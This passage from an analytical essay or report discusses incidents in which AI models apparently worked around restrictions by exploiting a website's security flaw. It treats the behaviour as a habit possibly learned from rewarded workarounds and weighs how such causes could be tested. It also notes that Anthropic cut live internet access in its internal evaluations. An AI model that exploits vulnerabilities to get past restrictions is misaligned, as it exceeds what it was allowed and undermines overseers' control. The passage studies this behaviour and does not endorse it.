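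These incidents cannot show where the goals were. The task came from people, the habit may have come from training, and the opportunity came from a website with a security flaw. Measuring how much each mattered would require a substitution test, such as giving the same task on the same website to a model that had never been rewarded for workarounds. A collection of incidents also leaves out most of the occasions when a model met a restriction and stopped.

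In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations while also correcting the training environments. If the behaviour disappears from those evaluations, that alone will not show whether the cause was the change in the models or in their surroundings.
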